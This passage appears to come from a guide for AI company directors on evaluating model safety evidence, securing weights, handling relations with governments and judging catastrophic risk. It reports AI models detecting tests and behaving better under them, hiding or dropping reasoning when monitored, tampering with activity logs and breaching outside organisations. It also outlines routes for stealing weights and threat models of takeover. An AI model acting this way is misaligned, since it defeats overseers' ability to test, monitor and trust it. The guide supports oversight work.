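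By 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability to help assess new models before release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, reports internal signs of evaluation awareness (recognition that it was being tested) in about 29% of the main behavioural tests, although the model had written nothing about it. When researchers suppressed those signs, the model behaved somewhat worse. This experiment is more useful to a director than the percentage, because it shows that evaluation awareness was improving the test results. It can't show the full size of the effect, because the model may also have represented that awareness in ways the researchers didn't suppress.

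The 29% for Mythos Preview and the 43% for Mythos 5.2 measure how often one particular state turned up, not how much of a model's behaviour anyone can explain. So when staff report that they looked inside a model and found no sign of deception, a director should treat this as one more test that found nothing, and ask how often the same tools find deception that colleagues have planted.

### How far to trust written reasoning

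Most recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers have people or other models check this reasoning for signs of trouble, and it often shows things that the final answer does not. AISI found that Mythos Preview was much more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading compared with its written reasoning. Someone who read only the outputs would have missed this.

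A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers put hints in test questions and looked at cases in which a model had used the hint to choose its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

The problem has probably grown since, because models need to write less. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without showing any working. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best. Recent models are also better at leaving out particular content when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models leave content out without being told to.

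Models may also write differently when they know someone is reading. In one test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less when told about a monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that some of the properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than they had expected.

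If a model's written reasoning reveals a plan to cheat, a director can take it very seriously. Innocent reasoning is weaker evidence, especially on a short task that the model could complete without writing anything down. The model has a harder time hiding what it is doing on a task that takes long and complicated thought.

### How developers answer these doubts

Developers accept much of this criticism. Google DeepMind says that Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

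AI companies mainly reply that they don't rely on a single test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes how OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, and has other AI agents look for misbehaviour. A model has less reason to suspect a test when it is doing real work. OpenAI also says that when its agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, their written reasoning still revealed the attempt.

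OpenAI says it tries to keep that reasoning useful by avoiding strong, direct training pressure on it. A model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions might simply stop writing them down. OpenAI has promised to report in its system cards how well monitors can read its models. Its study *Monitoring Monitorability* found that asking a model follow-up questions, and showing the monitor how the model reasons about them, makes misbehaviour easier to detect.

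Anthropic tries to make evaluation awareness harmless. Under its published principles, Claude may say that it suspects a test but should behave the same way regardless. That would solve the problem if it worked, but peralice's small experiment suggests it doesn't yet work reliably.

Using several safeguards is sensible, but a director should ask whether they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose that tests, monitors and interpretability each miss one dangerous behaviour in ten. If they fail independently, only one in a thousand will get past all three. But a model that recognises tests might also write less when it expects to be monitored. In the worst case, the three together would still miss one in ten.

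Outside evaluators could provide a more independent check if companies gave them enough access. Apollo Research (2026) argues that these evaluators now need to see inside models to deal with evaluation awareness. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo cited evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6.

### Questions about the evidence

Management should be able to answer most of these questions without new research. If it can't, the board should give the evidence less weight, though this doesn't mean the model is dangerous.

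- How many different situations did the test cover, and how high could the true failure rate be?
- What result would have made management hold the model back, and did anyone write it down before the test?
- Which tests did staff drop, change or leave out of the report?
- Who tried to bring out the dangerous ability, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off? Would a determined attacker have had more time or better tools?
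- If the finding is "no effect", how large an effect could the study have missed?
- What happens to the results when staff tell the model that it is in a test, or suppress its internal signs of suspicion?
- When colleagues planted a failure on purpose, did the monitors and interpretability tools find it?

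## What must directors know about security and hostile states?

A company can monitor its users, ban their accounts and withdraw a dangerous model, but these safeguards don't stop someone who has stolen the model's weights. Directors need security competence to judge whether the company's defences work, and national-security competence to judge what governments want from the company.

Boards can easily confuse expertise in national security with expertise in computer security, since people often acquire both in the same agencies. A retired ambassador may understand why a foreign government wants a model but not know whether the company's access controls would stop it. A security engineer who can assess those controls may never have had to decide how to respond to a request from a spy agency.

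### Why nobody can recall stolen weights

A company can't cancel stolen model weights the way it can cancel leaked passwords. Weights are a file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The thief can then run the copy on other computers, where the company can't see the requests or switch the model off, and use fine-tuning to remove most of the model's refusals. A court order is little use against a foreign intelligence service, which can also pass the file on.

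The damage has limits. Running a frontier model takes a lot of specialised chips, which a large state has and most criminals would need to rent. A newer model may also overtake it within months, but a model that can help somebody make a weapon in 2026 will still be able to in 2030.

The size of the file containing a model's weights helps defenders. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it over a connection of one gigabit per second in a little over two hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the computers holding the weights to one megabit per second, the same theft takes about three months, which gives the company time to notice.

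Such a limit protects only the copies of the weights stored behind it. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker mentioned that weights are sometimes stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A director should ask how many copies exist and where they are.

### Routes to the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, sets out what it would take to stop such a theft. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company that one of the report's authors runs. Most of these attacks involve an outside intrusion, an insider, a supplier or physical access.

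An outside intruder usually needs several steps to reach the weights. They might trick an employee into revealing a password, use that account to get into one with more access, and continue until they reach an account that can read the weights. The company has a chance to catch them at each step.

Insiders can skip most of those steps because they already have access. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing AI trade secrets. Over about a year, Ding had copied material into a notes application on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Developers now also have to treat their own AI agents as possible intruders, since Claude models broke into three outside organisations during testing, according to *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing*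 (Kelley, 2026).

A supplier's software often holds keys to its customers' systems, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one product may get into every company that uses it. Someone with physical access to equipment can remove a drive, plug in a device or tamper with a server before staff install it.

A thief may not need the weights if they can steal the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress. A later RAND report deals with these, which are harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of how its technology worked, the New York Times reported the following year. Executives told the staff and the board but not the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. A director could reasonably have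 asked how the executives knew that, and whether a private individual might sell the stolen details.

### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each by the strongest attacker its defences should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
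| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading cyber power | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The scale is useful to a board because it turns "our security is strong" into a claim about a particular attacker. But a level describes only one set of defences, so a company could protect its data centre at SL3 and still have a copy of the weights on a laptop that an amateur could break into. Companies may also work through a list of recommended controls without checking whether they would stop an attacker.

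SL5 is more a goal than a standard that companies can already meet. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt in 2026 at detailed requirements, covers defences that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states. The cautious wording is probably right, since nobody can test a defence against a secret billion-dollar operation.

AI may also be making the scale out of date. RAND measured attackers partly by people and time, and AI agents can now do some of the work of skilled hackers at much lower cost. Defences that would have held off ten professionals in 2024 might not hold off one professional with a few hundred agents in 2026. Management should therefore be able to say when it last reviewed its security level and whether it assumed attackers had AI.

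Developers reveal fairly little about how secure they are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing traffic. It said they should protect the weights from most attackers outside governments, but did not claim that they would stop a state or a sophisticated insider. Google's safety framework that year used RAND's scale, recommending about SL2 for models with dangerous biological or cyber abilities and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations did not show which level Google had reached. OpenAI's framework described its security requirements in its own terms.

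Developers can also show customers commercial certificates such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, which outside auditors issue after checking whether a company runs a sensible set of controls. These are worth having, but the audits don't test whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model. A board that wants to know its company's RAND level will probably have to hire people to attack the company, and give them a realistic budget.

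### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, told Anthropic that it had used its AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal systems. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), drawing on a Washington Post report, says the agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. In less than 12 hours they found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

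Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held customers' contact details and some basic account records. It said Cathedral had not reached the weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with Claude. Cathedral had tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed before it tried the suppliers' products.

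Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about what the episode means, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Cathedral argued that ordinary weaknesses in business software were enough to endanger the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national-security implications, broken the rules of the bug bounty programme it was working under, and failed to disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible.

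Both sides had something to gain, since Cathedral sells security tools to companies and the government, and Anthropic was filing to sell shares that month. The most useful opinion came from Alex Stamos, the head of security at the software company Cognition, who read the draft report at the Post's request. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem of a kind many companies have, and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

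Anthropic's account contains some good news for its directors. Its own software held up for days, and its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and cut off access the same day. But the monitoring may have missed the rest, and Cathedral was not trying as hard to hide as a spy would. Directors should ask for a timeline from the first entry to the first alert. They should also ask whether any account in those business systems could have been used to reach the weights, and what the Slack messages revealed, since some discussed advanced models.

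### A recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that somebody had put it there about two days earlier and that its contents were encrypted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarizes the prosecutors' announcement.

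The OpenAI conference room where a listening device was found had no camera, so the company installed one. According to the criminal complaint, the camera filmed an engineer entering on October 5 and looking behind the television. Earlier footage showed the same engineer, who was not authorized to use the room, near it about half a dozen times in September. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the engineer, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had used a productivity tool to ask about the company's meeting rooms and calendars, and left behind a bag containing a second device. The FBI arrested the engineer on October 9, and OpenAI dismissed them.

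In November the engineer pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. The defence says the arrest was a surprise and the engineer was proud to work at OpenAI (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

Prosecutors have not charged anyone with spying for Saudi Arabia, but they have suggested links to its government. They pointed to frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and a judge refused bail because of flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors also say a Saudi military official bought tickets for the engineer's wife and son to leave the country. The defence says this official is a relative by marriage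 and that the wife left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

The board could learn from the case before a verdict. Somebody hid a device in a room where executives talk, and it stayed there for about two days. An eavesdropper can learn the plan for the next model, or which security measures aren't working, without needing a password. The case also matters to directors who assume that only rivals such as China and Russia would want to spy on an American developer, because Saudi Arabia is a US partner and partners can want the technology too.

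### "No indications" that anyone took the weights

After the arrest, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data. Anthropic gave a similar assurance about Cathedral. Both companies may well be right, but, as with a safety test that finds nothing, a lack of evidence doesn't rule out a problem.

Suppose directors think there is a 10% chance that an intruder copied the model's weights, and the company then searches its logs and finds no sign of a theft. If the logs would record 90% of thefts, the chance falls to about 1%. If they would record only half, it falls to about 5%. Directors therefore need someone to tell them how likely the logs were to record a theft.

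An insider's theft is especially hard to find because it can look like normal work. If an engineer loads the weights every day for work, the theft will appear in the log as one more normal use. Staff may also have kept copies on machines that don't send logs anywhere, or deleted the relevant records. A skilled intruder might alter the records.

Directors can ask management to stage a theft of the model's weights. A trusted team tells only a few people beforehand, puts a dummy file the size of the weights where the weights are stored, and counts how often the security staff catch it being taken out. In June 2026, agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gave boards similar advice. They wrote that "it is not enough to have controls" and that leaders must be confident those controls will work in a real incident,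 according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

### What Paul Nakasone brought to OpenAI

In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general, to its board and its safety and security committee. Until that February he had led the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive American ones, and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force.

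A director who is an expert on how states choose targets and how long they keep trying can tell the other directors whether management's picture of the attacker is realistic. Someone with that background will also know which agency to call when something goes wrong, what help it can offer, and what it is likely to want in return.

The appointment drew immediate objections. Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who exposed the agency's mass surveillance programmes in 2013, called it "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on Earth." He worried that OpenAI holds the private conversations of a huge number of people, and that the NSA would like to read some of them. Critics had some grounds for this concern, because under Nakasone the NSA had bought commercial data about Americans' internet use without a warrant, as he acknowledged in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden.

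No public evidence shows that Nakasone gave the government access to anything. Critics also noted that OpenAI was moving closer to the military, but the company had dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, five months before he joined, so his appointment may have been more a result of that shift than a cause.

Nakasone's career also shows why the two competencies need separate checks. The head of a large agency decides what it should attack or defend and relies on specialists to configure the systems. Judging whether OpenAI's limits on outgoing traffic work requires somebody who has recently built or broken through such limits.

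### Whom to tell about a weakness in encryption

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

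In July, by contrast, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which explained attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, so publishing the method could have helped criminals attack it before anyone had time to switch. Secrecy was probably right at first, but the companies still had to decide whom to tell and how long to keep the rest secret.

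Telling the US government first can be complicated because the NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and these jobs can conflict. Some people in the agency may want a weakness fixed while others want to use it. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built a tool to exploit it. In 2017 hackers published the tool, and other attackers used it in WannaCry, an outbreak of malicious software that disrupted hospitals across Britain. A director who has worked inside the government would know to ask who there had received the findings, and whether any of them wanted the weaknesses to stay unfixed.

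In this case the NSA did press for a fix, calling on December 2 for an immediate speed-up of the move to the newer standards. But its notice described "a significant threat", while a statement it issued with two other bodies the same day found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) recounts that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and that cryptocurrencies plunged. An experienced official on the board might have warned that agencies rarely give a consistent message unless someone makes them agree on the wording first.

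The Rupture Brief objects that two companies and the officials they consult are becoming the only ones who know where the internet's cryptography fails. Most of the people who depend on that cryptography live outside the United States. Their governments and banks have to plan an expensive change without knowing what is wrong, while the US government does know. The companies' best answer is that everyone can protect themselves by adopting the newer standards, which doesn't require knowing the flaw, but this answer gets weaker the longer the switch takes.

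The joint statement does not mention either company's board. Directors should have known about the findings before the announcement, if only because the findings are now worth stealing. They should also have read the "White House Accord" that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited that day. According to Caputo and colleagues, Clayton said the accord committed the developers to act in the best interest of "the American people and the world". Directors need to know what their company has promised to do if those interests differ.

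### Claude and the war in Iran

Companies face more pressure over the same kind of judgment when the customer is the military. In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out.

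The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump's order. Maven, a military system built by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The system reportedly ran Claude at the time. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

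In June Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision on each strike, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike at Minab. His answer may have been honest, because a company can see how its public customers use a model but may see very little of what happens on a classified military network. The terms of the contract are therefore unusually important, since the company may never learn whether the customer has kept to them.

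Neither of Anthropic's exceptions would have stopped Claude from helping to suggest targets that officers then approved. A director with military experience might have pointed this out before the company signed, and asked how long officers would have for each target. At 1,000 targets a day, 100 people working round the clock would have nearly two and a half hours for each target and ten people would have about 14 minutes, but management could say in both cases that a human decides.

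Some directors might conclude that the company should not sell to the military at all. Others would answer that the armed forces will use AI whatever Anthropic does, and that a supplier with some limits is better than one with none. Security experience doesn't settle this dispute, but it can help the board understand what it would be agreeing to.

### Challenge, or the government's priorities

One argument for appointing former officials is that they make the board less dependent on management. Executives can defend almost any decision by invoking a foreign rival, for instance by saying that a delay would give China the lead. Most directors cannot test that claim. Someone who has read intelligence on the rival for years can ask for the evidence, and may know that the officials who study the rival disagree. Former officials also know that a government request is often an opening position,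 so they may be more willing than a businessperson to refuse one.

Critics answer that people who have spent thirty years serving a government tend to see the world as it does. They may see a powerful model mainly as something to keep from an adversary, and pay less attention to dangers that would hurt every country. They may be comfortable with secrecy that the public would not accept. Many still have friends in the agencies, and some advise companies that sell to those agencies. OpenAI's directors also face a legal difficulty, because on safety and security they are allowed to consider only the company's mission to benefit humanity, whose interests are not the same as those of the United States.

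Secrecy also makes these directors hard to challenge. If a former intelligence chief tells the board that a threat is serious but that the details are classified, the other directors can only decide whether to believe it. US rules let a company with classified contracts keep the secret material from directors who lack clearance, so one or two people may oversee that work alone.

Little evidence shows which effect is stronger, because boards rarely publish what such directors say in meetings. The objections seem most serious when one former official is the board's only source on both security and government. A second director who knows information security and has never worked for an intelligence agency could check the technical claims without access to secrets. The board could also ask former officials to declare their remaining ties and to stay out of decisions about contracts with the agencies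 they used to run.

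## How should directors judge catastrophes that are unlikely but irreversible?

Most directors learned to judge risk in businesses where mistakes are frequent and survivable. A retailer that opens a hundred shops can see which ones fail, close them and choose better sites next time. That experience is a poor guide to whether an AI company should risk a disaster that has never happened and that nobody could undo.

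### Where business experience misleads

No AI model has caused a catastrophe, so directors have no past cases to count. They can study near misses such as the Hugging Face break-in, but nobody knows how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe.

A long run of successes is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. NASA flew its space shuttles 24 times before Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. On several of those flights, hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets, and each safe return made the damage seem more tolerable. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while engineers' estimates were closer to 1 in 100. Nobody could tell from the flight record who was right, because even at 1 in 100 there was a 79% chance of 24 safe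 flights in a row. By the time NASA retired the shuttles in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimates.

An AI company's clean record is even weaker evidence of safety than NASA's, because NASA flew much the same vehicle each time, whereas each new model can do things its predecessors couldn't. And if a catastrophe would leave no board to meet afterwards, every board that meets will see a clean record, however large the risk was.

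### What expected loss leaves out

A director calculates an expected loss by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results. A 4% chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $40 million. An insurer that covers thousands of such risks can budget $40 million for each one, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. A company with only $500 million can't rely on that average, because it has a 4% chance of going bankrupt. This is a tail risk, the risk of a rare and extreme outcome, which lies in the thin "tail" of a graph of possible losses.

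Tail risk builds up when a company repeats a gamble. Suppose each new model has a 90% chance of doubling a company's value and a 10% chance of destroying it. A board that judged each release separately by its expected value would approve every one, since each multiplies the company's value by 1.8 on average. But the company would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten releases and a 12% chance of surviving twenty.

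The answer also depends on whose losses the board counts. Suppose a release would earn $5 billion for a company worth $1 trillion, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion and the release looks like a good deal to them. The world's expected loss is $10 billion, twice the profit. OpenAI's agreement with California requires directors to consider the world's loss, because they must consider only the mission when they decide safety questions.

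Expected-value calculations don't work for the worst outcomes, because somebody has to invent a value for the loss. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a one-in-a-billion risk rules out every release. But if the diseases that AI might cure are given nearly as much weight, almost any release is acceptable. Even if everyone accepted the same value, directors would still have to decide separately whether they may impose the risk on people who never agreed to it.

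### Paul Christiano's 4%

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led OpenAI's alignment work, is a director who joined the company's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated a 4% chance over the next year, and 15% over the next three, that rapid progress in AI leads to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". He thinks AI may soon do all the work of AI research, and that the resulting feedback loop might produce superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within about six months. He also worries that reinforcement learning could motivate AI agents to seek power and hide what they do.

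A constant risk of 4% a year would add up to 11.5% over three years, because the chance of getting through all three is 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96, or 88.5%. To reach 15% after a first year at 4%, the risk would have to rise to about 5.9% in each of the second and third years. So Christiano seems to expect the danger to grow, but this is weak evidence, because a steady risk of 5.3% a year would also give 15%, and the difference between 4% and 5.3% is small for a rough guess.

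Christiano presents the figures as rough guesses. He writes that they state his subjective beliefs and show roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and that he does not claim to have a model that produces "precise or stable estimates". They weren't stable. Over the next ten weeks he gave several more:

| Occasion | What might happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, September | Loss of control within a year | 4% |
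| Statement, September | Loss of control within three years | 15% |
| Lecture, November | Within a year, misalignment stops people living normally, because they are dead or enslaved or through collateral damage | "maybe 20 percent" |
| Lecture, November | AI takeover, if developers build AI as fast as they can | about 50% |
| Podcast, November | AI takeover within a year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |

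The lecture figures come from Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, and the podcast figure from an interview by Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Much of the spread comes from differences in what Christiano was estimating. The 20% covers more kinds of harm than the 4%, and the 50% assumes that nobody slows down. Even the podcast figure may differ less from September's than it appears to, because 4% is proportionally closer to 10%, which is two and a half times as large, than to 1%, which is a quarter as large. But he had probably become more worried. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

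A director who hears such a number should first ask what event it refers to and what it assumes the company will do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers choose to do. If Amodei is right, a board gains little by arguing over whether 4% is correct and would learn more by asking Christiano how far the figure would fall if the company took a particular step, and why. Christiano has already named one such step. Speaking as a private citizen, he told Patel that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Constantin reports that he thought this would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve.

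### Who forecasts such things well?

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's calibration within a year, because they make a new forecast every day. Nobody can check Christiano's 4% this way. A year without a catastrophe is 96% likely if the risk is 4% and 99.6% likely if it is 0.4%, so a quiet year would hardly favour one estimate over the other.

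Researchers have therefore looked at whether people who are good at forecasting other things agree about catastrophes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 people. Some were experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's summary of the results, reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

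*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion moved neither side much, even though the organisers paid participants for persuasive arguments. The experts were also an unusual sample. Readers of the announcement pointed out that about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Half the experts also dropped out before the end.

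The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions by 2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. Across four AI tests, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. Neither group underestimated every technology, since both expected green hydrogen to cost less than it did.

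People who forecast the short-run questions well were no more or less worried about extinction than people who forecast them badly, so a board can't use the tournament to decide which group to believe about catastrophe. The results do support asking several people, because the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

Later evidence on the pace of AI is similar. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. OpenAI announced an AI solution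 to one of the seven in September 2026. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Directors who tend to dismiss management's forecasts of rapid progress as salesmanship should take Todd's results seriously. But an executive who correctly predicts when a powerful new model will arrive could still be badly wrong about how it will behave and whether people will lose control of it. The executive also has commercial reasons to sound confident about both timing and safety. In the debate about catastrophe, Todd's results matter mainly to people who think the risk is low because powerful AI is decades away. They should raise their estimates, while people who think the risk is low because alignment will turn out to be easy have less reason to change their minds.

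Estimates still differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), published two days after Christiano's statement, experts put the chance of a catastrophe involving AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Christiano's estimate of 15% over three years is 50 times the experts' 2030 figure and covers a shorter period, although the experts may have had a different kind of event in mind.

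The institute now also publishes forecasts of catastrophic risks by a group of AI models. AI forecasters are reasonable to try on ordinary questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they match or beat the best people, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professionals outperformed the ten best AI systems, but not by a statistically significant margin. But nobody can check an AI's calibration on catastrophes either, and a board would be unwise to let a company's own model judge how dangerous the company's models are.

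### Is 4% false precision?

Engineers and scientists are used to probabilities that come from counting failures, and many would object that a figure like 4% is false precision, because it sounds like a measurement but is only somebody's opinion. A survey of the public connected with the 2022 tournament gives this objection some support. People's estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording would affect experts less, because most had already considered the subject, but nobody had tested that.

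But leaving out the number doesn't make the judgment any better founded. Directors who approve a training run have decided that its risk is acceptable, whether or not anyone has given an estimate. If they describe the risk only in words, they can also disagree without noticing. The main text of Christiano's statement refers to "a meaningful risk", which one director might take to mean 1% and another 40%, although the numbers in the footnote rule out both.

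A rough number may be precise enough for the decision. Suppose the directors agree to delay a training run if they think its chance of leading to a catastrophe is above 0.1%. If one director estimates 0.5% and another 5%, both should vote to delay, and they don't need to settle who is right. If the estimates are 0.01% and 5%, they need to find out why they disagree. The objection is still a good reason not to put 4% into a spreadsheet, multiply it by several other guesses and present the result as a finding.

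### What a board can decide in advance

A board can prepare for these decisions before they become urgent. It can first agree on a risk tolerance, a statement of how much risk it will accept and for what purpose. US nuclear regulators, for instance, use a guideline of about 1 in 100,000 a year for the chance that a reactor accident releases a lot of radioactive material early on. An AI company can't calculate its risks nearly that well, so its tolerance would have to include conditions, such as not training a more powerful model until the company can detect a staged theft of the current model's weights.

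Directors and executives can also write down their forecasts separately, before they discuss a question, so that nobody adopts the chief executive's figure. The most useful questions can be answered within months, such as whether the security work will finish on time or whether outside testers will find a serious flaw that the company's own staff missed. After a few dozen of these, the board will have some idea whose forecasts are well calibrated. It still won't know who is right about catastrophe, but it may discover that management is usually too confident about deadlines for safety work.

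The psychologist Gary Klein popularised another exercise, the premortem. Everyone imagines that the plan has already failed badly and writes down why. People who would hesitate to criticise a popular plan find this easier, because they have been told to assume it failed. Their explanations may be far-fetched, but even one plausible explanation that no existing safeguard covers gives the board something to investigate.

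A tripwire is an observable event that triggers a response the board chose beforehand. Dario Amodei has proposed something similar in law, under which the government would block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). To make this a tripwire, somebody would have to specify the thresholds, what counts as a matching improvement, and who decides. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This may be sincere, but it isn't a tripwire, because he didn't specify what evidence would change the company's mind.

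Even a precise threshold may be set at the wrong level. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than wait for a model to reach a threshold. Computing power is much easier to measure than safety, so such a limit would leave less room for argument, but it might also restrict harmless work.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

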